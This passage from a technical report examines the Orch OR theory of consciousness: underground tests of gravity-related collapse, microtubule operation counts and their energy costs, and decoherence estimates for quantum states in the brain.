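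The amount of radiation expected depends on R0, the width over which the model spreads out each particle's mass. Some spreading is unavoidable, since E_G would be infinite for a perfect point and collapse would be instantaneous. Diósi treats R0 as an unknown constant for experiments to determine. Penrose sets it to the spread in the nucleus's position, which leaves nothing to adjust. The radiation is proportional to 1/R0³, so halving R0 makes it eight times stronger.

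Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead reduces cosmic rays almost a million-fold. They surrounded a germanium crystal, 8 centimetres in both diameter and length, with copper and lead and recorded photons for about 62 days in 2014 and 2015. They counted 576 events in the energy range they analysed, compared with the 506 predicted by their simulation of known radioactivity.

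They calculated that collapse would add 1.8 × 10^-29 / R0³ events, with R0 in metres. In the cold crystal, the position of a germanium nucleus is spread over about 5 × 10^-12 metres, and using this for R0 gives about 144,000 extra events. The data allow no more than about 114, so R0 must be at least 5.4 × 10^-11 metres, with 95% probability. The surplus of 70 events, whatever its cause, is far too small to match the prediction.

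Later searches have raised the minimum R0. A 2022 result from the Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium experiment, corresponds to 8.7 × 10^-11 metres in the same convention. Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, used a dark-matter detector containing several tonnes of liquid xenon and again found no significant excess. They put R0 above 4.5 × 10^-10 metres at 95% confidence, over eight times the Gran Sasso bound. Diósi's model remains viable if R0 is larger still, but a very large R0 would make collapse too slow to explain why people never see superpositions. For objects about 10 micrometres across, this sets an upper limit of around 10^-7 metres. The XENONnT data also excluded, for the first time, the values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber originally suggested for their model without gravity, at least in its standard form.

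### What the searches mean for Orch OR

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Curceanu, Diósi and colleagues applied the Gran Sasso bound to tubulins. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reports their finding that a collapse within 25 milliseconds would need about 10^23 tubulins if the nuclei move by roughly their own size. The whole brain has only about 10^20. The number needed is so large because the shift is tiny compared with R0, so the two blurred mass distributions almost coincide and the difference between them has very little gravitational energy.

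If whole tubulins moved by about their own width instead, 10^12 of them would be enough. But the brain would have to keep them in a joint superposition far beyond anything physicists have achieved in the laboratory. The team judged Orch OR highly implausible when based on the simplest collapse model, and left open whether a more sophisticated model could make it plausible.

McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, accepts the calculation but objects that nobody had advocated the version it refutes. Penrose gives a lifetime for superpositions but no equations for the collapse itself, so his proposal predicts no radiation. Donadi and colleagues originally wrote that their result ruled out Penrose's proposal in its present formulation. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and two others from the original team, now conclude more narrowly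 that the experiment excluded Diósi's equations combined with Penrose's choice of R0, and did not test the lifetime formula on its own.

This is correct. Donadi and colleagues derived the radiation from the lifetime formula and one further assumption, that collapses happen at random moments, as radioactive decay does. Hameroff and Penrose had made the same comparison in 2014. But to avoid the radiation, Penrose must deny that collapse gives particles a sudden kick, and his 2026 paper does so by appealing to relativity. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which events are simultaneous, so they can disagree about whether one branch of a superposition vanished before the other became definite. To some of them, the object might seem at risk of disappearing altogether. Penrose concludes that once collapse occurs, the object has really been on the surviving branch ever since the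 two separated. Its path is then smooth, with no jump to cause heating or radiation. McQueen calls the idea interesting and mind-bending, but notes that it lacks exact mathematics.

Orch OR has another problem that doesn't depend on radiation. The estimate of 2 × 10^10 tubulins treats each carbon nucleus as a ball with a radius of 2.5 × 10^-15 metres. Penrose's own approach would use the spread in the nucleus's position, and Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that the size of this spread is very uncertain. In cold germanium, the spread is 2,000 times that radius. When the shift is much smaller than the spread, the required number of tubulins grows roughly as the cube of the spread. This scaling also explains most of the increase that Derakhshani and colleagues found. If carbon nuclei in tubulin are as spread out as germanium nuclei in a cold crystal, the required number rises about eight billion-fold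 to more than 10^20 tubulins, which is at least as many as the entire brain contains.

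## Microtubules as computing elements and the operation counts drawn from them

Orch OR needs a structure in the brain that can hold a large superposition and influence which neurons fire. Penrose had no candidate when he published *The Emperor's New Mind*, because he did not know about microtubules. Hameroff had argued since the 1980s that microtubules process information, and his early versions of this idea involved no quantum mechanics. His operation counts come from those versions and are the only part of the theory that gives a number to compare with a brain compute estimate.

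### What microtubules do

A microtubule is a tube 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide. Its wall usually has 13 columns of tubulin. Each tubulin has an alpha half and a beta half and touches six neighbours, so the wall resembles a slightly skewed honeycomb.

Microtubules support the cell and separate its chromosomes when it divides. In neurons, the motor proteins kinesin and dynein carry supplies along them between the cell body and the synapses. Another protein, tau, binds to the microtubule wall and appears to affect where the motors deliver their cargo. In Alzheimer's disease, tau comes loose and forms tangles.

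Mature neurons do not divide, so their microtubules can last much longer than those in most other cells. In the axon, the fibre that carries spikes away from the cell body, microtubules all point the same way. In the dendrites, the branches that receive signals, they are shorter, point in both directions and connect to one another through other proteins. Hameroff thinks this arrangement suits them to processing information.

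A neuron can't work for long without the transport that microtubules support, so thought depends on microtubules much as it depends on the blood supply. Hameroff makes the stronger claim that the pattern of tubulin states along the microtubule wall is itself a computation.

### From synapse to spike

In the simplest version of the theory, each tubulin is a switch with two states. It is an electric dipole, with a positive and a negative end, and the dipoles of its six neighbours push it towards one state or the other. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues simulated a microtubule wall made of these switches in 1990. Patterns moved along the wall, collided and produced new patterns. A grid whose cells all follow local rules like these is called a cellular automaton, and some cellular automata can run any program. The simulation shows that microtubules could compute if tubulins switched according to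 these rules, but not that real tubulins do so.

Hameroff and Penrose propose that synapses supply the input to microtubules. When a synapse is active, calcium enters the dendrite and activates an enzyme, CaMKII, which has six arms on each side. The arms have the same spacing as the tubulins in the microtubule wall, so the enzyme might attach phosphate groups to up to six tubulins at once, writing six bits.

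The tubulins then enter a superposition, which spreads along the microtubule and to others in the same neuron. It reaches other neurons through gap junctions, protein channels that connect the interiors of neighbouring cells. In *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?* (1998), Hameroff notes that a gap junction spans only 3.5 nanometres, compared with 30 to 50 at a chemical synapse. He considers this narrow enough for quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses a barrier it lacks the energy to overcome. In their 2014 review, he and Penrose list tunnelling through gap junctions as untested, and suggest that microtubules in separate neurons might become entangled without it.

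A quantum computation must be isolated from its surroundings, but a brain has to respond to the world. In Orch OR, microtubules therefore alternate between isolated quantum phases and classical phases about 40 times a second. Hameroff originally proposed that a gel of the protein actin forms around the microtubules during each quantum phase and then dissolves to let signals in and out. The 2014 review treats the gel as unnecessary, citing reports of quantum effects in warm microtubules without it.

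Each quantum phase ends in a collapse, which leaves every tubulin in a definite state. These states are supposed to influence whether the neuron fires. A neuron fires when its voltage passes a threshold, and recordings from awake animals show that this threshold varies from one spike to the next. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules are responsible for the variation. But the threshold could also vary because ion channels, the pores that generate the spike, respond to the neuron's recent activity and open partly at random. The variation is therefore consistent with an influence from microtubules but isn't evidence of one.

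Another proposal is that tubulin states guide the motor proteins and so determine which synapses grow stronger. This is more plausible biologically, because motor proteins do carry supplies along microtubules. But it is also much slower and would not give the brain a fast processor, because supplies can take hours or days to reach a distant synapse.

### Hameroff's arithmetic

Hameroff estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying three numbers:

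operations per second = neurons × tubulins per neuron × switches per second

If a neuron contains 10^8 tubulins and each switches 10^7 times a second, the neuron performs 10^15 operations per second. This equals Carlsmith's central figure for the whole brain. With 10^11 neurons, the total is 10^26 operations per second, or 100 billion times Carlsmith's figure. Hameroff has also published versions with other inputs:

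| Version | Tubulins per neuron | Switches per second | Operations per neuron per second | Operations per brain per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hameroff, 1998 | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^16 | 10^27 |
| Hameroff's 10^26 version | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^15 | 10^26 |
| Hameroff and Penrose, 2014 | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 | 10^27 |

The 2014 review gives only a figure per neuron, which the last entry multiplies by 10^11 neurons. Between 1998 and 2014, the estimated number of tubulins rose a hundredfold and the estimated switching rate fell a hundredfold, so the result did not change.

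Neither switching rate comes from observing tubulins switch. The 1998 rate is based on how quickly proteins in general change shape and on simulations that advance in nanosecond steps. The 2014 rate, 10 megahertz, is close to a frequency at which one laboratory reported that single microtubules conduct alternating current unusually well. But an object such as a radio aerial can resonate at 10 megahertz without storing a new bit in every cycle.

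The same arithmetic gives implausible results for other cells. Hameroff's 1998 figure of 10^7 tubulins per cell applies to cells in general, so *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, would perform 10^16 operations per second, a tenth of what he attributes to all the synapses in a human brain. He suggests that the computing capacity of tubulins could explain how *Paramecium* swims, avoids obstacles and finds food without a nervous system. A human liver, which has at least as many cells as the brain has neurons, would have about the same capacity as the brain. The formula doesn't account for how stable or well connected the microtubules are, though Hameroff could argue that neurons differ from other cells in both respects.

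These counts are classical, so an ordinary computer could in principle simulate the whole lattice. At ten FLOP per update, simulating a lattice that performs 10^26 operations per second would take 10^27 FLOP/s, which is far beyond existing hardware but finite. Hameroff describes the 1998 count as classical and says that such an increase in capacity would not by itself explain consciousness. He introduces quantum computation and collapse to explain it.

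The collapses produce far fewer results than the count of 10^26 operations per second suggests. With 2 × 10^10 tubulins in each conscious moment and 40 moments a second, collapse selects 8 × 10^11 tubulin states per second, roughly a hundred trillion times fewer. The quantum evolution before each collapse might perform a great deal of computation, but counting classical switches doesn't measure it.

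### Counting state changes in living matter

The physicist Philip Kurian derives another very large count in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025). His count is based on tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and occurs in tubulin and many other proteins. His group reported that networks of tryptophan in protein fibres can share a single absorbed photon and re-emit it faster than one molecule could, an effect called superradiance. He calculates from the lifetimes of the excited states that the bundle of fibres in one axon could perform at most 10^13 operations per second.

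An operation here is a change from one quantum state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. The Margolus-Levitin theorem sets a minimum time for such a change:

τ ≥ πħ / 2E

E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. An ultraviolet photon of the kind Kurian considers has about 7 × 10^-19 joules of energy, which allows roughly 4 × 10^15 changes per second. Kurian rounds this to 10^15, so the fibres are within a factor of 100 of the limit.

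The theorem applies to any physical system, whether or not it computes anything useful. A molecule that absorbs light and re-emits it performs operations in this sense, even if nothing selects the input or uses the output. Kurian writes that most of the operations in living things, as in other matter, consist of "computing the dynamical evolution" of their particles. A stone also performs operations of this kind. His figure is an upper limit on how fast the fibres can change state, but it doesn't show that they process information for the neuron.

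Kurian does not give a total for the brain, but one bundle in each of 10^11 neurons would give 10^24 operations per second. His total for life on Earth, about 10^41 per second, counts every fibre separately and allows 1,000 fibres per axon. Counting the brain's fibres the same way would give 10^27 operations per second, which happens to match two versions of Hameroff's estimate.

Sustaining these rates with light would take far more energy than living things have available. If every operation used up a photon, a bundle working at full speed would consume 7 millionths of a watt, and the brain's 10^11 bundles would consume 700,000 watts. A neuron's share of the brain's 20 watts could supply fewer than 3 × 10^8 such photons per second, even if the neuron used energy for nothing else. For all life on Earth, 10^41 operations per second would require about 400,000 times the sunlight that reaches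 the planet. Reusing photons would reduce the energy needed, but fibres that emit light lose most of it unless something recaptures it. The rates are therefore best read as limits that living things never approach.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, tried to verify Kurian's totals and got very different results. They count only changes that living things spend energy on, such as making or breaking a chemical bond, and find 10^33 to 10^35 per second for all life. For the brain they count the signalling molecules that bind at synapses:

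10^11 neurons × 10 spikes per second × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 10^4 molecules ≈ 10^19 per second

At half an electronvolt per molecule, this takes about 0.8 watts, which the brain can supply. But counting each firing of a neuron or synapse as one operation gives 10^15 to 10^18 per second, and counting only the information in spike trains gives a few times 10^12. Estimates for the same brain in a single paper thus differ by a factor of more than a million, depending on what counts as an operation.

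*Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025) applies the same speed limit to a slime mould, calculating separate upper bounds from the organism's fluid mechanics, chemical energy, kinetic energy and interactions with light. *Physarum* is a single cell with no neurons, so a large bound of this kind cannot be a sign of human-like intelligence. Converting any such count into FLOP/s would also require knowing how much arithmetic it takes to reproduce each operation's effect on behaviour, which none of these calculations addresses.

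### What the operations would cost

Energy is a stricter test of Hameroff's count. Carlsmith calculates from the Landauer limit that the brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each of 10^26 switches per second overwrote one bit, the brain would need at least 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times its actual power. The heat would warm it by about 60°C every second. Versions of the count that reach 10^27 would require at least 3 megawatts.

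Kurian notes that many enzymes, including the one that copies DNA into RNA, dissipate about 14 times the Landauer limit at each step. At that rate, the brain's 20 watts would power only 5 × 10^20 steps per second, and 10^26 steps per second would require about 4 megawatts. Microtubules would also have to share the 20 watts with everything else in the brain, including the ion pumps that make electrical signalling possible.

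Defenders of quantum computation in the brain can reply that the limit does not apply to reversible operations, whose input can always be recovered from their output. An isolated quantum state evolves reversibly until it collapses. Some classical schemes also avoid or reduce the energy loss. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) mentions momentum computing, which might go below the limit, though possibly at a lower speed. It adds that such a method may be an unlikely first step for living things.

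This reply is sound in principle, but it doesn't justify the 10^26 figure. Hameroff's count treats tubulins as a classical automaton in which patterns collide and merge. When different starting patterns can produce the same result, the original pattern can't be recovered from it, so information is lost. Someone could design a reversible automaton, but nobody has shown that tubulins follow its rules.

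Even a reversible computer must clear old results before it can reuse its memory, and clearing them takes energy. For Orch OR, resetting 2 × 10^10 tubulins 40 times a second would take only a few billionths of a watt at the Landauer limit. The energy objection therefore rules out the large classical count but not the proposed collapses.

Correcting errors could take much more energy. Heat and stray electric fields disturb qubits, and removing the resulting errors means discarding information about them. A brain performing 10^26 operations per second and using all 20 watts for error correction could remove only one bit of error for every 15,000 operations. Hameroff suggested that error-correcting codes might run along the spiral paths in the microtubule wall, but he didn't specify a code or an error rate.

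Kurian includes error correction in his own calculation, allowing up to ten bits of error per operation. He finds that a brain whose fibres operated at their maximum rate would give off up to about 100,000 watts. He calls this sustainable because over 30 years it would use only 0.1% of the energy equivalent of the brain's mass. But the brain gets its energy from food and cannot convert its own mass into energy, so the figure should be compared with the 20 watts the brain uses. He also accepts that any real computer with a finite number of parts will dissipate some energy, because it cannot keep track of everything in its surroundings.

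### Whether tubulin can act as the switch

All of this assumes that tubulin can switch between two states. *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, an early statement of the theory, describes those states as different shapes of the protein. One half of a tubulin can tilt by about 30 degrees, and Hameroff proposed that electrons in a small water-repelling pocket control the tilt. If the electrons were in a superposition, the whole protein would be too. The protein's shape could also affect which molecules bind to the microtubule, so the computation could influence the cell.

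In 2009 the chemists Laura McKemmish and Jeffrey Reimers and three colleagues argued that the change of shape cannot work this way. That change depends on GTP, a molecule that stores energy. Splitting GTP releases energy and tends to bend the tubulin. This reaction is irreversible, whereas a qubit must be able to switch back and forth between its states. A tubulin in the microtubule wall normally can't replace the spent GTP until it leaves.

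They also objected that driving rapid switching with GTP would take too much energy. Splitting one GTP molecule releases at least about 5 × 10^-20 joules, so 10^26 switches per second would require about 5 megawatts. But if the 2 × 10^10 tubulins in a conscious moment each switched only once every 25 milliseconds, they would use less than a ten-millionth of a watt. The irreversible chemistry is the more basic problem because it remains at any switching rate.

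Hameroff and Penrose accepted that GTP could not drive the switching, and by 2014 they had dropped the large shape changes. They describe their earlier account as "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading". They instead propose electric dipoles in the electron clouds of ring-shaped groups of atoms inside tubulin. These dipoles arise from London forces, weak attractions between molecules whose electrons shift slightly in response to one another. McKemmish and colleagues had objected that the electrons in a single benzene ring are spread evenly around it, leaving no separate states to switch between. Hameroff and Penrose agree about single rings but say they always meant groups of two or more.

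The 2014 review also introduces magnetic dipoles as the now preferred alternative. These come from spin, a quantum property that makes electrons and some nuclei behave like tiny magnets. An electron's spin has two basic directions, so it is a natural qubit.

Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013), in *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness*, responded soon after the review appeared online. They object that London dipoles are momentary fluctuations, not states that could store a bit. For spins, the review does not specify which nuclei the brain would use as qubits, or how. They argue that nobody can test the theory until it specifies the qubit's states, how qubits become entangled and what keeps them coherent. This criticism is fair, because although an array of rings might have collective states that could serve as a qubit, the review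 does not provide the energies and lifetimes needed to show this.

The changes also make other parts of the theory harder to defend. Spins can be easier to isolate than whole proteins, but flipping a spin need not move any mass, and Penrose's collapse depends on mass being in two places at once. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that shifting electrons by a nanometre would move nearby carbon nuclei by a few femtometres (10^-15 metres), which they consider enough for collapse. For spins, they say only that the effect on the nuclei is "less clear". A spin would also need some way to influence tau, motor proteins or ion channels, whereas a change in the protein's shape could have influenced them more directly.

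### Fröhlich condensation

Orch OR also needs a way to make vast numbers of tubulins act together. Hameroff relied on a 1968 proposal by the physicist Herbert Fröhlich. A large molecule can vibrate in many ways, each with its own frequency. If a cell supplies energy faster than these vibrations lose it, the surplus may collect in the lowest-frequency one, so that the whole structure vibrates in step. According to *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics*, this happens only when the energy supply exceeds a threshold and the system is out of equilibrium. Hameroff proposed that the vibration acts as a clock for microtubule computation and helps protect the quantum state.

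In another 2009 paper, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues distinguished weak, strong and coherent forms of the effect. In the weak, classical form, enough energy collects to affect chemical reactions, but no large quantum state forms. They concluded that only this form could occur in microtubules. Substantial condensation at room temperature would require parts of the system to be hotter than 500 kelvin (about 227°C), which would destroy the protein. Even then, the vibration would be too incoherent to protect a qubit.

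Hameroff and Penrose reply that the 2009 model treated a microtubule as a single line of tubulins. An earlier simulation by Alexei Samsonovich and colleagues used a two-dimensional sheet and found strong vibrations at points matching the sites where other proteins attach. The objection to the model's geometry is reasonable, but a pattern of strong vibrations can be entirely classical. Hameroff and Penrose also argue that laboratory reports of resonances in real microtubules have superseded the simulations, but it would take further evidence to show that those resonances involve a strong or coherent condensate. Reimers and colleagues had already interpreted an earlier report of 8-megahertz vibrations as a weak condensate.

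### The supply of tubulins

Danko Georgiev argued that neurons do not contain enough tubulins for Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose answer that the tubulins for a conscious moment can be spread over as many neurons as necessary. In 2014 they estimated 20,000 neurons, assuming that 0.1% of each neuron's 10^9 tubulins take part. Hameroff had reached the same figure in 1998 by assuming 10% of 10^7 tubulins per neuron. Combining the lower tubulin count with the lower percentage would give two million neurons.

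The arrangement of tubulin in the microtubule wall could further reduce the supply of suitable microtubules. Orch OR works best with the A-lattice, in which the alpha half of each tubulin sits beside the beta half of the next. Studies of mouse brains have found mostly the B-lattice, in which alpha sits beside alpha and beta beside beta. Hameroff and Penrose reply that these microtubules contain several seams where the pattern changes, so about a third of the structure may be A-lattice. They add that microtubules might switch between the two, and that the B-lattice could also work, though less well.

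They also say that versions of the theory with faster collapses could involve 10^18 tubulins in 10^9 neurons. By their own count, that is every tubulin in those neurons, including those in axons, although elsewhere they expect only a small fraction to take part. Because the number of neurons, the fraction of tubulins and the type of lattice can all be adjusted, a shortage of tubulins within any one neuron cannot rule out Orch OR. A requirement larger than the whole brain's supply could rule it out, and the calculations based on more spread-out nuclei give requirements that large.

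## How long quantum states could survive in the brain

Orch OR requires tubulins to stay in superposition until gravity collapses them, which takes about 25 milliseconds in the standard version of the theory. Nobody has measured how long a superposition lasts inside a living neuron, so the debate has relied on calculations. For microtubules, the best-known estimates run from 10^-13 to 10^-1 seconds. Most of the disagreement comes from the distance each calculation assumes between the two positions the matter occupies at once.

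### How surroundings destroy a superposition

Suppose a grain of dust in water is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. When a water molecule bounces off the grain, the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the grain was. The molecule now carries information about the grain's position, which is enough to destroy the superposition for all practical purposes. This process, called decoherence, needs only one collision, even though each collision barely moves the grain and friction needs a great many to slow it down.

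The physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long quantum superpositions could last in the brain in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (preprint 1999, published in *Physical Review E* in 2000). He suspects that people who expect long-lived superpositions there have confused decoherence with friction. He compares the decoherence time with the time the system takes to do anything of interest. If decoherence is much faster, superpositions disappear before they can affect the outcome, and classical physics describes the system well enough.

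### A neuron that fires and rests at once

When a neuron fires, sodium ions rush in through its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would therefore have those ions both inside and outside. Tegmark considers an axon 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres wide, with all but a thousandth of its surface insulated. He calculates from the change in voltage that about a million ions cross the membrane.

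The two positions of each ion are about 10 nanometres apart. At body temperature (310 kelvin), a collision with a water molecule or another ion reveals an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision shows which side of the membrane the ion is on. The whole superposition ends when any one of the ions collides with something:

τ ≈ 1 / (*N n σ v*)

Here *N* is the number of ions in superposition, *n* is the density of particles that can hit them, *σ* is the target area for a collision and *v* is the typical speed. A superposition of one ion would last roughly 10^-14 seconds, so a superposition of a million ions would last about 10^-20 seconds. Tegmark gets the 10^-20 figure both for collisions with other ions and for collisions with water molecules.

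Ions that never collide with the displaced charges also cause decoherence, because the electric force on them depends on where those charges are. For a single ion at a distance *a*, Tegmark derives

τ ≈ *a*³ √(*mkT*) / (*N g q*² *s*)

where *m* is the ion's mass, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature, *g* is the constant in Coulomb's law, *q* is the charge of one ion and *s* is the separation between the two superposed positions. Because *a* is cubed, the nearest ion matters most. For the firing neuron the result is about 10^-19 seconds.

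Some of Tegmark's inputs are crude. The salt concentrations he quotes come to about one ion per 400 water molecules, but he uses one per 5,000, which if anything makes his calculated lifetimes too long. He also ignores that water weakens electric forces up to 80-fold. Including this effect would make the lifetime he calculates for ion collisions several thousand times longer, but it would not change the one for collisions with water molecules, which is as short as his original ion figure. Even a neuron that fired by moving a single ion would stay in superposition for only 10^-14 seconds.

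Tegmark compares these lifetimes with the 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds that neural activity takes. The gap is at least sixteen orders of magnitude, and no plausible change to the inputs could close it. Hameroff and his co-authors agree that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, and say that Orch OR does not require this.

### A kink in a microtubule

For microtubules, Tegmark uses a model in which the tubulins' electric dipoles point one way along part of the tube and the opposite way along the rest. The boundary between the two parts, called a kink, can travel along the tube, and the opposing dipoles give it a net charge. With 18 calcium ions on each of the 13 columns of tubulin, this charge is about 940 times that of an electron.

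Tegmark then imagines a kink in a superposition of two places at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. He puts the nearest ion about the same distance away and rounds the charge to *N* = 1,000. These inputs give the superposition a lifetime of 3 × 10^-14 seconds, which he states as 10^-13. He leaves out collisions with water molecules, since some theorists think the water in and around microtubules is part of the quantum system, and he counts only one of the thousand or so ions at similar distances. A kink takes about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross a short microtubule, several million times longer than the superposition would last.

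Tegmark concludes that simulations of the brain can ignore quantum coherence. Quantum events might still make some neural activity unpredictable, but a random number generator would reproduce that.

He also argues that finding a longer-lived quantum system in the brain would not make consciousness quantum, because the system would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. That argument does not rule out quantum computation, because a quantum computer also loses its superposition when someone reads the answer, after the computation is finished. Nuclear spins, which decohere far more slowly than displaced charges, might therefore compute something and pass on a classical result.

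### The reply from Orch OR's defenders

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński answered Tegmark in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules? Decoherence and Biological Feasibility*, a 2000 preprint that *Physical Review E* published in revised form in 2002. They object that he tested a theory nobody holds. The kink comes from a classical model of how energy moves along microtubules, whereas in Orch OR each tubulin is in a superposition of two shapes. The objection is fair, so his estimate of 10^-13 seconds doesn't directly apply to their theory.

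They then adapt his formula. Microtubules attract a layer of oppositely charged ions that screens their charge within about a nanometre, so Hagan and colleagues describe tubulin by its dipole moment instead of a net charge. This gives

τ ≈ *a*⁴ √(*mkT*) / (3 *g q p s*)

where *p* is the dipole moment. They also use a much smaller separation and allow for the way the surrounding fluid weakens electric forces, which multiplies the lifetime by the fluid's dielectric constant. Putting their inputs into the formula one at a time shows how much each change contributes:

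| Change | Lifetime multiplied by | Lifetime afterwards (seconds) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's inputs | – | 3 × 10^-14 | Kink model |
| Dipole instead of net charge, with the nearest ion 14 nanometres away | about 100 | 4 × 10^-12 | Simulation based on tubulin's measured structure |
| Separation of 2.4 × 10^-15 metres instead of 24 nanometres | 10 million | 4 × 10^-5 | Assumption of Orch OR |
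| Dielectric constant of 10 | 10 | 4 × 10^-4 | Chosen value; water's measured constant is about 80 |

Hagan and colleagues report survival times of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, slightly shorter than these inputs give. A later review, *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010), puts the total correction at about 10^10, which agrees with the table.

The dipole moment of tubulin is the only part of Hagan and colleagues' critique that rests on measurement, and it matters least. Microscopists had recently worked out the protein's atomic structure, and a simulation based on it gave a dipole moment of 1,714 debye (the usual unit for molecules), with a component of 337 debye along the microtubule. That simulation leaves out the protein's flexible tail, which carries much of its charge. Hagan and colleagues also object that the units in Tegmark's charge calculation do not match,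 but they do if his polarisation means dipole moment per unit length, and a reversal of polarisation does leave a net charge at the boundary.

### The separation that decides the result

The reduction in *s* accounts for seven of the ten orders of magnitude. Hagan and colleagues take the new value from Penrose's theory of gravitational collapse, in which the relevant distance is how far the atomic nuclei move, about the width of a nucleus. But ions in the surrounding fluid respond to electric charge, not to the gravity of nuclei. In the version of Orch OR they were defending, the superposed states differ in the position of an electron and the shape of the protein, so charge moves too. If any charge moves by a nanometre, it affects nearby ions, however little the nuclei shift.

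With Hagan and colleagues' distance and dielectric constant, Tegmark's formula gives a superposition lifetime of about 10^-9 seconds for a single electron's charge that moves by one nanometre, at least 10,000 times shorter than the lifetime they calculated. Their distance also favours a long lifetime, because they measure it from the centre of the hollow tube, whereas the tubulins are in its wall, within a few nanometres of fluid. Reducing the distance from 14 to 4 nanometres in their formula would shorten the lifetime about 150-fold, although the dipole approximation is no longer reliable that close.

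These lifetimes are also for one tubulin, but Orch OR needs about 2 × 10^10 tubulins in a joint superposition. If every tubulin has its own nearest ion, each ion helps distinguish the alternatives, and by Tegmark's reasoning the lifetime is divided by the square root of the number of tubulins. That reduces 10^-4 seconds to less than 10^-9. If each tubulin also moves an electron's charge by a nanometre, the lifetime falls to about 10^-14 seconds, close to Tegmark's original figure. So even if Tegmark modelled the wrong superposition, the one in Orch OR would not necessarily last longer.

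Hagan and colleagues' calculation is also a defence of a qubit that Orch OR's proponents have since dropped in favour of dipoles, as *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) and *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) both note. A separation the width of a nucleus is even harder to justify for electric dipoles, because the two states differ in where the charge is.

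Hagan and colleagues add that their longer lifetimes invalidate Tegmark's derivation, which holds only when decoherence is much faster than anything the system does by itself. They are right, but their own figure of 10^-4 seconds comes from the same derivation, which can't establish that figure if it doesn't hold for lifetimes that long.

### Whether the formula fails at low temperature

In Tegmark's formula, the lifetime of a superposition grows with the square root of the temperature. Hagan and colleagues point out that superpositions would then have the shortest lifetimes near absolute zero, which contradicts experience with cold quantum devices. They conclude that the theory behind the formula is probably wrong.

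*Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 preprint by Rosa and Faber, traces the problem to an approximation. The formula holds only if the position of the surrounding ion is spread over much less than its distance from the superposed object. The spread increases as the ion gets colder, so the approximation fails at low enough temperatures. At those temperatures, Rosa and Faber derive a different formula, in which the lifetime increases as the temperature falls.

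At body temperature, the uncertainty principle requires a spread of only about 0.008 nanometres, about 3,000 times less than the distance to the ion. The spread would equal that distance only at about 40 millionths of a degree above absolute zero, so the objection does not apply to a living brain. Tegmark also deliberately used the smallest spread that quantum mechanics allows. A real ion in warm fluid moves about more, which would shorten the lifetime.

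Rosa and Faber also tried the dipole formula with Tegmark's separation of 24 nanometres and found about 10^-10 seconds, which shows again that the longer lifetimes depend on the smaller separation. Their own estimates are less useful because their table and text disagree. The table lists 10^-9 seconds for interactions with ions and 10^-16 for dipoles, but they write that both fall between the results of Tegmark and those of Hagan and colleagues, which can't be true of 10^-16. They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, and suggest that decoherence, rather than gravity, might end each conscious moment. They acknowledge that this would remove the non-computable element that Penrose wanted collapse to provide.

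### Water, energy and gel

Hagan and colleagues argue that protection by the cell could extend survival from 10^-4 seconds to the time Orch OR needs. They cite neutron experiments showing that several layers of water molecules near protein surfaces are more orderly than in ordinary liquid water. This order might reduce disturbance from collisions with water molecules, but Tegmark had already left those collisions out of his microtubule estimate. Ordered water therefore doesn't lengthen his figure unless it also keeps ions away.

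They also compare microtubules to lasers, which stay coherent at room temperature because a power source continually replaces the energy they lose. In microtubules, the energy might come from GTP, which tubulin splits. They do not estimate how fast this energy would have to arrive or how much longer the superposition would last. The comparison is also weak because supplying energy keeps the light waves in a laser beam in step but does not preserve a superposition of two different beams, which is closer to what a quantum computer needs. They also do not estimate how much error correction would lengthen the superposition's lifetime.

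They give a number for only one form of protection, the actin gel that might surround bundles of microtubules. They suppose that the gel orders the water throughout a bundle and moves the nearest disturbing ion about ten times farther away. They calculate that this lengthens the lifetime a thousandfold, to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds. That increase matches the cube of the distance in Tegmark's formula, but their own dipole formula uses the fourth power, which would give a factor of 10,000.

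Cell biologists have observed actin gels forming and dissolving quickly, including where neurons release their chemical signals. But these observations don't show that a gel would keep ions hundreds of nanometres away from a microtubule. That is unlikely on Hagan and colleagues' own account, because the ions that screen the microtubule's charge lie within about a nanometre of its surface, inside the gel.

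The published version is more cautious about this step. Both versions give 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds before accounting for the gel. With the gel, the preprint's abstract gives 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds without qualification, whereas the journal's abstract claims only a gain of three orders of magnitude, and only if Tegmark's formula accurately describes the effect of distance. That condition is doubtful because, according to the same paper, his approximation does not apply to Orch OR.

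### Later calculations

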